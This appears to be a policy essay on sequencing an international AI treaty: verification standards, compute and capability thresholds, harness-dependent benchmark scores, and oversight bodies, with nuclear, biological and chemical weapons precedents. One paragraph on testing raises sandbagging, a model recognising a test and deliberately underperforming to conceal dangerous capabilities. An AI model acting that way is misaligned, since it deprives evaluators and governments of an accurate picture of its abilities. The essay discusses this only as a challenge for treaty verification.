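A diplomat who promises to sign "once verification is good enough" needs to know what would be enough. Each government has its own adequacy standard, a political decision about how much undetected cheating it will tolerate. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, argues that technical evidence can narrow the options but cannot settle this decision. For example, an engineer can estimate how many hidden training runs a verification system would miss, but the government still has to decide how many it should tolerate.

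Daley worries most that the search for better verification can keep raising the standard. Suppose B fears what A's analysts could learn from its power readings and offers only monthly totals. A's experts can then no longer rule out a hidden run of moderate size. Opponents of the agreement in A's legislature cite this gap and refuse to ratify without hourly readings. A would learn more about B's laboratories from these than from the original proposal, so B becomes more afraid of spying and restricts access further. That leaves more doubt, and the standard rises again. Advances in AI speed up this process because better analysis of the same data both detects more cheating and extracts more secrets.

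Some of the doubts will be genuine, but Daley expects others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements", since an opponent can always describe another way to cheat. The 1963 dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over the number of yearly inspections in a nuclear test ban was also about how much uncertainty to accept.

Daley suggests several ways to slow the process. Monitoring systems should have what he calls filterability, meaning they separate information about compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this works across a whole agreement against a hostile state. He would also have experts test claims about evasion under scenarios the parties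 agree on in advance, with funding disclosed and tests independently repeated, so that any new objection would have to come with evidence. The model for joint testing before a treaty is the Group of Scientific Experts, which worked on monitoring nuclear tests for two decades, though Daley wants much shorter cycles for AI.

No AI agreement has yet gone through this process, so the strength of the argument is a matter of judgement. Its weakest part is probably the link between assurance and disclosure. Limits on the connections between chips would give A considerable assurance while revealing little about B's models, and a neutral data centre is an attempt at filterability on a larger scale. But Daley is surely right that a better instrument alone will not settle what is good enough. A and B could agree before the tests on how large a hidden run they must be able to detect, how soon and with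 what probability. They would then already be negotiating the threshold, so even a strict verification-first policy cannot leave the rule entirely until later.

### A rough deal first

*The Scramble*, a post from September 2026, recommends the opposite order. It starts from the moment a US president becomes seriously alarmed about superintelligence, AI far more capable than humanity as a whole. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect, but the post predicts that an AI emergency would be more like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days and left the main decisions to about fifteen people. A government in that position would have to use whatever methods it already had.

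The post calls the first two to four weeks "the scramble", in which the US government decides to act and negotiates an initial deal. Three phases follow:

- Phase 1 is an interim deal that buys about three months. The leading American companies sign a charter, China joins the arrangement, and both countries accept crude and intrusive checks on the largest data centres. The limit does not stop all AI development. It takes effect before recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can understand or control.
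- Phase 2 is a durable deal that includes other countries and has mature verification, possibly with the involvement of Congress.
- Phase 3 is the development of safe superintelligence, if people want it and know how to build it.

The argument for this order is mainly about resources. The post estimates that fewer than 100 people work seriously and full-time on verifying frontier AI, and predicts that an interim deal could multiply the effort by a hundred or a thousand. For scale, it cites the $4.6 trillion that the US government provided in COVID relief, one-thousandth of which would be $4.6 billion. It would therefore be wasteful for the few existing experts to work now on elaborate devices that a government would not trust in the first days of a crisis. They should instead prepare inspection procedures, satellite and thermal monitoring, and ways to trace chips through the supply chain.

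Waiting for perfect verification could also make verification harder, in ways that better instruments might not fix. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* predicts that a later US–China deal would be harder to verify because both countries would have spent years producing chips as rivals. If nobody counts those chips as they leave the factory, inspectors will later have to reconstruct where they went.

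Those who want stronger checks first can reply, with Harack and colleagues, that an agreement is unlikely to change much if nobody can detect violations. For the rough deal, *The Scramble* would concentrate checks on the few data centres it expects could carry out the dangerous training runs. But Scher and Thiergart argue that a ban would lead a state that wanted to cheat to spread the work over smaller sites, perhaps with a few thousand chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor those as well.

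A three-month deal also gives the parties little to lose. In the earlier example, cooperation was worth 10 a year to B, so three months of it would be worth only 2.5. Unless B expected the durable deal to follow, it would have almost no reason to give up a gain from cheating. The interim deal would then be most likely to collapse when talks on the durable deal were going badly. If an inspector found ambiguous evidence in the second month, the parties would have no agreed way to settle what it meant.

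If the secure processor in the table took two years even with ample money, the parties would have to renew a three-month deal seven times before it was ready. The post may be right that nobody would trust the device at the start, but somebody has to start work on it early for it to be available at all. The post does allow for some delay on the American side, since it estimates that China would need roughly ten to fourteen months to reach the point where the United States had stopped. That would cover a few extensions but not the whole two years.

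The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Amodo also wants new devices to work alongside intelligence, audits and whistleblowers, and *The Scramble* calls for more work on attestation that governments could use quickly. Counting chips and rehearsing inspections now would be useful under either order. The think tank IFP considers some preparation justified despite great uncertainty about how far AI will speed up its own development. However, it warns that "pacing", the usual word for slowing AI development, could describe many different policies.

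### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest case of states signing a ban first and trying to add verification later. It opened for signature in 1972, after the United States renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969. It prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling them, but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

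The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty residents, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but did not grasp the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in it, defected in 1989, seventeen years after the signing. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. With a seventeen-year delay in detection, the largest safe step in the earlier example would fall from 40 to about 1, even if detection were eventually certain.

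From 1995 the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, objecting that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would endanger commercial secrets and its own work on defences against biological attack. Daley fears that verification for AI could likewise be judged both too weak and too intrusive. He notes that disputes over export controls also contributed to the protocol's failure. In 2022 the members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with verification among its subjects, but Daley wrote in August 2026 that the convention still lacked a standing system of verification.

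The Biological Weapons Convention is evidence against the hope that signing an agreement will bring the resources to verify it. After more than fifty years, the convention still lacks them. It did help make biological weapons disreputable, and a state that wants them now has to hide or deny it. But the Soviet programme ran in secret without much difficulty, and a decisive AI training run might have to stay secret for only a few months.

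Two differences make the comparison less discouraging for AI. First, biology is unusually hard to inspect. As Daley explains, using work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. Data centres have mixed uses too, but a large one is at least easy to see. Second, the convention has no expiry date, so members that were content without inspections could let the talks fail and keep the treaty as it was. Members of an interim AI deal that lapsed after three months would have to agree on better verification, knowingly renew the rough deal or lose the limits altogether.

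## Settling thresholds first

Negotiators could instead agree on capability thresholds first and work out the inspections afterwards. Engineers would then know what they had to detect, and governments would know what they were giving up.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP. These thresholds helped the drafters decide how many chips a state could safely leave unmonitored. They allow groups of chips with up to the equivalent computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

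The same assumptions show how long a hidden site would need to break bans at different levels:

| Ban on runs above | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 years | 32 years | 320 years |

The threshold therefore determines which buildings inspectors have to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably identify a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 would fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from one study of public data, so intelligence agencies may do better, but it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Inspectors enforcing a ban at 10²⁷ could probably concentrate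 on large sites, unless a cheat linked many small ones. At 10²⁴, they would also have to look for sites small enough to fit in a container.

The exact threshold matters just as much to governments. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that include a ban, with thresholds ranging a thousandfold, from MIRI's 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. By MIRI's count, between 50 and 100 models were already above its threshold in mid-2025, so frontier developers would have to train new models on a smaller scale than they already had. A government that had agreed only to "a limit on frontier training" would not know whether it had agreed to such a reduction.

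### Counting computation and testing capability

The EU's AI Act and the MIRI draft both set thresholds for training compute. Crossing the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP brings a developer extra duties, as Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) explains, whereas the MIRI draft would make any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP illegal.

A developer can estimate the computation before a run begins. Developers usually multiply 6 by the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and by the number of tokens (the fragments of text the model learns from). A model with 10¹¹ parameters that learns from 10¹³ tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, a government would report this estimate to the agreement's technical body in advance, with the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing.

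The draft also prevents some ways of lowering the count. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and a developer might argue that operations on them should count for less. The draft counts these operations either in full or as their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. It also sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models.

Companies have gone further than governments in using capability thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI test their models for some dangerous capabilities and refer to them in their risk policies. Each company chooses the threshold and the test, runs the test and interprets the result. Campaigners for international red lines want governments to adopt similar rules, but A could hardly let B's companies do all of this themselves.

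A capability threshold directly targets what people fear. MIRI's drafters say they would prefer one, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it exists. They define superintelligence by capability, as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so their draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence.

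A test after training may come too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Testing saved copies during the run would give earlier warning, and the MIRI draft lets the technical body request such copies and pause the run. But the inspectors would first need to know that the run was happening, so even with a capability threshold, they would need something like a compute threshold to know where to look.

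### Why a fixed number ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If they need r times less each year, a run of C FLOP after t years achieves what a run of

C × rᵗ

would have achieved at the start. The MIRI draft uses a rate of 3 times a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after two years achieves what 9 × 10²⁴ did at signing. At 6 times a year, the figure is 3.6 × 10²⁵.

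If negotiators set the compute limit first, it becomes outdated while they negotiate everything else. Even if algorithmic efficiency only triples each year, it grows by a factor of 243 over a five-year negotiation. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow capabilities that required 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP when they chose it. To hold capability at the original level, they would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half of the draft's monitoring threshold.

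Nobody knows the true rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves. The familiar figure of 3 times a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, also from a 2024 study.

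Other methods give very different answers. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only about 1.6 times a year when the amount of data and model size stay fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for individual models that matched earlier ones with less computation. It finds yearly reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but describes this method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds yearly gains of 16 to 60 times for models from 2023 to 2025, including those from refinement after initial training.

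| Yearly gain | Source | What 10²⁴ FLOP achieves after two years, in FLOP at signing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 to 6 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 4 × 10²⁴ to 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| About 10 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10²⁶ |
| 16 to 60 times | MIRI | 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.6 × 10²⁷ |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI estimates catch-up progress, meaning how quickly developers can reach a capability level that somebody has already reached. This is arguably the most relevant rate for a treaty, because the danger below the threshold is that a small developer reproduces capabilities that once required a very large training run. But developers may catch up partly through distillation, training a small model on a larger one's output. A ban on larger models would eventually leave them less to copy, so catch-up progress could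 slow.

The gains also depend on the scale of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests, from experiments on small runs, that the gain over ten years might be only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. It also finds that most of the progress at larger scales came from one change, the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to the next two years, which might bring another such change or none. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the gain is probably several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more, but that the estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions.

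Parties could revise the number regularly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that an expert panel do this, and notes that the European Commission can already update the EU's figure without full approval from the European Parliament. MIRI's drafters would also make the number go out of date more slowly by banning research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Barnett thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need a ban like this. But inspectors would then have to find out what researchers were working on, which is harder to establish than the number of chips in a building.

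### Computation spent on using the model

A training threshold doesn't count the computation a model uses after training. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts. If its owner lets it try thirty times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. With enough computation, the owner can get an answer that would otherwise require a better model, without any further training. Repeated attempts help most when the right answer is easy to recognise, as with a program that either runs or crashes. Models can also use extra computation to reason for longer before they answer.

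Ansari suggests that a capability that normally takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the developer made up the difference with more compute when running the model. He does not derive this hundredfold saving from an experiment, but it would bring a training run at the old American reporting threshold down to MIRI's limit. The EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code all base their duties on training compute and do not count the compute used to run a model. Developers can also stay below a training threshold by reusing parts of existing models or fine-tuning them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

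Drafters could try to count both kinds of computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of their logarithms, which has the form

a × log(training) + b × log(use)

With invented weights of a = 1 and b = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in use would make up for a tenfold cut in training. The paper calls the measure imperfect. The main difficulty for a treaty is that inspectors have to approve a training run before there is any use to measure, and the owner can increase use at any time.

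The loophole may be narrower than it sounds. Barnett observes that if a model needed a lot of computation to become dangerous in use, perhaps only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those. Ansari examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of models and finds that fifteen rely on technology already used commercially. But he rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, so they would help A regulate its own companies more than help B trust A.

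### The tester is part of the threshold

A capability threshold avoids both problems in principle, because it applies regardless of how the developer achieved the capability. But a model's test result depends heavily on how the tester sets up the test.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what the model can remember. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize published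 both results on the same day in September 2026.

Suppose A and B had banned any model that scored above 80% on a test like ARC-AGI-3, though ARC-AGI-3 itself does not measure danger. B could cite the higher score as evidence that A had broken the agreement, and A could cite the lower one in its defense.

There are reasonable arguments for both harnesses. ARC Prize uses the Standard one to compare different companies' models under the same conditions. OpenAI argues in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that tests should use the settings in which customers use a model. In its own trial on the public games, two such settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3%. A company selling a model prefers the higher score, but it would have a strong incentive to argue for the Standard harness if a treaty banned high-scoring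 models.

Even careful readers can mistake a harness's effect on a score for a difference between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness.

The safest rule would be to count the highest score that any qualified tester could obtain, but then no score would be final. Sol's result nearly tripled without any change to the model, so a model that A had lawfully released in January could exceed the threshold in July because somebody wrote better software around it. The treaty would have to specify whether A must withdraw the model, and A could not withdraw copies that people had already downloaded.

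A model that recognises a test may also deliberately do badly at something dangerous, and testers would then mistake concealment for inability. This possibility weakens Righetti's argument that a failed test is reassuring. Sol's first score weakens it too, since a poor harness can make a capable model look weak without any deception. Scholefield and colleagues list situational awareness, which would include recognising a test, among the dangerous capabilities that some proposals would test for.

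When test results are uncertain, it matters who bears the burden of proof. Righetti would look for tests that could persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a hypothetical randomised trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil, who have proposed a treaty, would require developers to provide evidence of safety. If one score were above the threshold and the other below it, A could go ahead under Righetti's approach but would have to stop under theirs. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, so a strict version of Miotti and Wasil's rule might stop almost everything. Two governments that agreed on a capability threshold would still have to agree on who runs the tests, what software they use and what to do when results conflict, which would amount to designing an oversight body.

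### Whose lead the line protects

The choice of threshold also affects which country is ahead. Suppose country A's largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and country B's used 5 × 10²⁵ (both figures are invented). If they ban new runs above 10²⁶ but let everyone keep existing models, B can double its largest run but never match A's. The agreement would preserve A's lead, except for what B could gain through better algorithms. If they instead ban runs above 10²⁷, A would reach the limit first and have to wait while B caught up.

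A ban at 10²⁴ would stop both from training anything as large as their existing models. A would keep its better model for now but could no longer use a larger stock of chips to stay ahead. MIRI's drafters acknowledge that their plan cedes the American technological lead. In the Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use, China has about 1.1 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips. It may have more, since the ownership of millions of chips is less certain. An equal limit on each training run would cancel much of the American advantage in chips, while a freeze on each country's stock of chips would preserve it. Washington and Beijing would therefore probably disagree about what to count as well as where to set the threshold.

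As a fixed limit on computation ages, it also affects the balance between countries, because the country with better algorithms gets more from every permitted run. A government that expects to lead in algorithms may therefore be happy to let the limit go out of date. Other countries could be shut out of the frontier altogether. The MIRI draft offers them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, but its governing council starts with only two members, the United States and China.

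Fearon argues that states bargain hardest over terms that will last. Starting with the threshold would therefore put the hardest bargaining first, before the parties had discussed the inspection rights or votes they might accept in exchange for a less favourable threshold. They would also learn early whether any threshold was acceptable to both, which might save them from spending years on verification for an agreement neither wanted.

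### Lower lines and extra indicators

One reply to the ageing problem is to start low. If dangerous capability takes D FLOP at signing and the ban is at C, the ban stays below the danger for

log(D / C) / log(r)

years. Suppose D is 10²⁷ (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one). A ban at 10²⁴ then lasts about six years if efficiency improves 3 times a year, nearly four years at 6 times and three years at 10 times. At 60 times, it lasts about twenty months. Lowering the line tenfold adds about two years at the slowest of these rates and about seven months at the fastest.

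A low threshold might also become outdated more slowly if efficiency gains are smaller at small scales. However, the smallest runs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* are far below any proposed threshold.

The MIRI proposal sets its threshold at 10²⁴ partly to leave such a margin. Its precedents for a numerical limit are the 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests and the 1922 naval treaty, which made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships. But a low threshold forbids many models that would have been harmless and requires inspectors to look for much smaller sites. Barnett favours acting early because governments may recognise a dangerous level only after developers have passed it. That is a good reason to leave a margin, but it does not show how large the margin should be.

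Drafters could also use several indicators. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals that add the number of parameters, the training data or the expected capabilities. A capability test adds more than the other two because it can identify a model that efficient training kept below the compute threshold. The number of parameters tends to rise with computation anyway, and nobody has a standard measure of data quality.

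How indicators are combined matters as much as which indicators are chosen. Suppose a compute threshold and a capability test each miss 20% of dangerous models, and their mistakes are independent. If an agreement covers models that meet either criterion, it misses only 4% of dangerous models. If it covers only models that meet both, it misses 36%, and a developer can escape coverage by staying below whichever threshold is easier to avoid. The "either" rule is much safer, but it covers more harmless models. Governments might accept that if covered models had to be examined, but probably not if they were banned.

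### Reporting instead of banning

Mistakes about the threshold do less harm when it triggers a reporting duty rather than a ban. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance and allow the other side to monitor it, with only undeclared runs prohibited. If the threshold is too low, developers have extra paperwork. If it is too high, the other government misses a warning, but neither side has given up an industry because of a bad estimate. A and B could therefore set a reporting threshold lower than they would set one for a ban, and change it more often.

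Reporting also makes the dispute over leads less severe, because both sides can keep training. The dispute remains, however, because the country in front has more to reveal and may still prefer to stay out of an agreement. Declaring a dangerous model does not make it safe. It gives the other government time to object or prepare, but that time is of little use if the government has no effective response.

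The reports could also supply evidence for a later ban. If this year's best models at 10²³ FLOP matched last year's at 10²⁴, the parties would know that efficiency had improved about tenfold at that scale. MIRI's drafters intend their monitored band, between 10²² and 10²⁴, to give the technical body this kind of information so that it can adjust the thresholds. This evidence would give A and B a better basis for choosing a limit than today's estimates, but they would have to accept continued development while they gathered it.

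The monitored band in the MIRI draft, however, is much stricter than a reporting duty. Inspectors from both countries must approve each run, so either government could hold up its rival's medium-sized projects, even just by failing to respond. An online version of the treaty, published on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, uses the same 10²² threshold but lets a run proceed if the international agency does not respond within thirty days. The agency can extend this period repeatedly by giving notice, though the government concerned can appeal against excessive delays.

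## Creating the oversight body first

The oversight body is responsible for the rules on who approves a training run and how long they may take. Negotiators could therefore create the body first, then have it help them settle the threshold and the verification methods.

Suppose countries A and B set up a small agency before they agree on any limit. It hires forty engineers from each country and trains them together. In the first year, the engineers test power meters and re-run sample computations at one data centre in each country, and they publish the error rates. When the governments later disagree about whether inspectors could enforce a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, they have measurements that both sides helped to collect and a council where they can debate them. If they reach an agreement, trained inspectors can start work immediately.

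An oversight body is easier to create than a limit because governments give up only some privacy at the test sites, but it might never have a limit to enforce. Governments tried creating the body first with nuclear energy in 1946 and again in 1957.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve members to propose ways of restricting atomic energy to peaceful uses. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the American proposal on 14 June.

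In his speech *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Bernard Baruch called for an international authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, and license and inspect all other atomic activities. Only the authority could research atomic explosives. Baruch believed it had to be the best-informed organisation in the field to tell dangerous work from harmless work, and he expected that distinction to change with new discoveries. Ownership would also simplify inspection, because any dangerous plant the authority did not run would be an obvious violation.

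Baruch estimated that a country might have a bomb within twelve months of seizing one of the authority's plants. He therefore argued that punishment had to be quick and that the five permanent members of the Security Council should not be able to veto it. The United States would wait until "an adequate system for control" was working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of its existing ones and handed over its knowledge.

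The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order five days later. States would first sign a convention against making, keeping or using atomic weapons. They would destroy their stocks within three months. They would also pass laws to punish violators within six months, according to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand). Meanwhile, one committee would study the exchange of scientific information and another how to ensure compliance. Gromyko also insisted on keeping the veto. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, relays one historian's view that Soviet statements were deliberately vague about the form of control.

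Both governments had agreed in December 1945 that the commission should work in stages, each building confidence for the next. They disagreed about which stage should come first, because each order left one side at risk. Under Gromyko's terms, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before any inspector could check whether another country was building one. Under Baruch's terms, one of the authority's earliest tasks would have been to survey the world's uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its deposits while the United States could go on making bombs.

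American planners had wanted this protection. According to Wu, Vannevar Bush, a scientist on the committee that prepared the policy, argued that the United States had sent most of its troops home and depended on the bomb, whereas the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the arrangement collapsed halfway, all the working plants would still be on American soil. The consultants who drafted the first version of the plan had been reluctant to include stages because they thought this would imply distrust of other countries. They gave way, but neither they nor Baruch set a date for the end of bomb production. Baruch also did not define "adequate," so the United States could have used its own standard to decide when its turn had come.

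The commission adopted its first report on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *New York Herald Tribune*). The report drew largely on the American proposals and included the ban on vetoes. But the commission could only make recommendations, which the Soviet Union could still veto in the Security Council, and the Council returned the matter to the commission in March 1947. The Soviet Union voted against a second report that September. In a third report in May 1948, the commission admitted that the talks had reached an impasse. They ended in November 1949, soon after the world learned of the first Soviet bomb.

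### Whether order was the real obstacle

Some accounts treat the dispute over order as a main point of disagreement. A history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, says that the United States refused to give up its deterrent without adequate controls, and that the Soviet Union abstained on the grounds that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Wu treats the stages as one of three main disputes, along with the veto and whether the authority should own dangerous plants or only inspect them.

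Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, the two powers had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had for international control. On this view, a better order of steps would not have saved the talks.

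The Soviet leadership may never have wanted an agreement. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, written by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center using papers from Stalin's archive, notes that Stalin had launched in August 1945 a crash programme to build a bomb, and that it made sense for him to criticise the American plan while presenting a reasoned alternative. Forty years later, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. If so, the Soviet argument about order was mostly a way to reject the plan without seeming unreasonable.

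Changes in the Soviet position offer a partial test of whether order was the only obstacle to a deal. In July 1946 Gromyko argued that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned his superiors that they looked opposed to any verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. Later, according to a 1949 parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand, the Soviet Union was prepared to let the ban and the controls take effect simultaneously. If order had been the only obstacle, this should have made a deal possible.

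It is an imperfect test, because relations had become much worse by then and Soviet scientists had nearly finished or already tested their bomb. Gromyko was also recalling events from decades earlier, and Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Most plausibly, the dispute over order was genuine, since each proposal exposed the other side, but settling it would not have been enough.

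The votes help explain why the veto mattered so much. Ten of the commission's twelve members supported the majority plan, and in 1948 the UN General Assembly approved it by forty votes to six, with four abstentions. The Soviet government would have seen an authority that decided by majority as controlled by the United States.

### How the IAEA grew

Governments tried again with a much less ambitious institution, the IAEA. It began work in 1957, after President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. No treaty yet limited which countries could have nuclear weapons. The agency could inspect only projects that it had helped or that the governments concerned had asked it to supervise.

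This narrow mandate gave the inspectors time to learn. Their first rules, from 1961, covered only smaller reactors. In 1964 the United States let them inspect the Yankee power station in Massachusetts, which gave them practice at a commercial plant. By 1968 the agency had rules for large reactors and for the factories that make and reprocess nuclear fuel.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature that year and took effect in 1970. It required members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, the agency's term for its checks, on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The treaty left the details to agreements between each state and the agency but set a timetable. Talks on the first agreements had to begin within 180 days, and the agreements had to take effect within eighteen months after that. An IAEA committee wrote the model agreement in less than a year,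 probably helped by the agency's decade of practical experience.

These comprehensive safeguards resemble the compute accounting that Baker and colleagues propose. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none is missing. They aim to notice in time if a state diverts roughly enough for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium. But their routine visits covered only agreed points at declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the NPT, had run a large secret programme, partly at a site they had visited for years.

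In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol in response. States that adopt it declare much more, including their uranium mines and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples to look for traces of secret nuclear work. The protocol is voluntary, so some members still have only the older safeguards.

The IAEA's history shows that a modest body can later take on serious responsibilities. However, the NPT took effect thirteen years after the agency was founded, and stronger inspections took another twenty-seven. The agency's powers also grew mainly when governments were already alarmed. In even a third of those forty years, frontier AI would have moved far beyond any capability threshold set at the start.

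The IAEA also had an easier task in one respect. The NPT allowed the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons to keep them and did not require them to accept inspections, so the United States and the Soviet Union were mostly agreeing to inspections of other countries. An AI agency would have to start by inspecting the United States and China, the two countries best able to refuse.

### How the OPCW started

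The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was created after the rules it enforces. Governments spent years negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention and opened it for signature in January 1993, with lists of controlled chemicals and a long annex on inspections. A temporary preparatory commission then started work in The Hague to set up the OPCW.

The commission's staff recruited and trained inspectors, chose equipment and wrote manuals. The convention was due to enter into force 180 days after the sixty-fifth ratification, so the staff knew in advance when they had to be ready. It took effect in April 1997, and inspectors made their first visits within weeks. The commission failed to settle some practical questions and left them to the new organisation, but these did not stop it from opening.

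The OPCW could move quickly because its staff knew which chemicals to look for and what access they would have. But governments had to solve the hardest problems before its preparatory commission existed. For AI, those problems include tests that do not yet work well enough and devices that nobody has installed at scale. An early agency could help develop these tests and devices, while a preparatory commission on the OPCW model would come too late.

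### Designs for an AI body

Wasil and colleagues describe proposals for an international institution that would set standards, check compliance, look for unauthorised development or certify national regulators. The existing national AI safety institutes offer a looser alternative, since they already study risks and share research. The most detailed design is the Coalition Technical Body in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The three differ most in who can block a decision:

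| | Agency modelled on the IAEA | Network of national institutes | Coalition Technical Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | A 35-member board, with 13 seats for technically advanced states and 22 elected ones | No binding votes on other members | The United States and China decide by consensus, and each can veto the body's decisions |
| Access | Inspectors visit declared sites and report to the board | Each institute sees what its own government or companies provide | Inspectors from both countries approve monitored runs on site, and staff review the code and data |
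| Staffing | International civil servants | National officials and researchers | Technical divisions under a director-general, with signatories' representatives in the research division |

Most decisions of the IAEA's board need only a majority, so Iran and its supporters could not stop the board from voting 27 to 3 in 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council. A or B would find it harder to obstruct a similar AI agency, but each would risk being outvoted, as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

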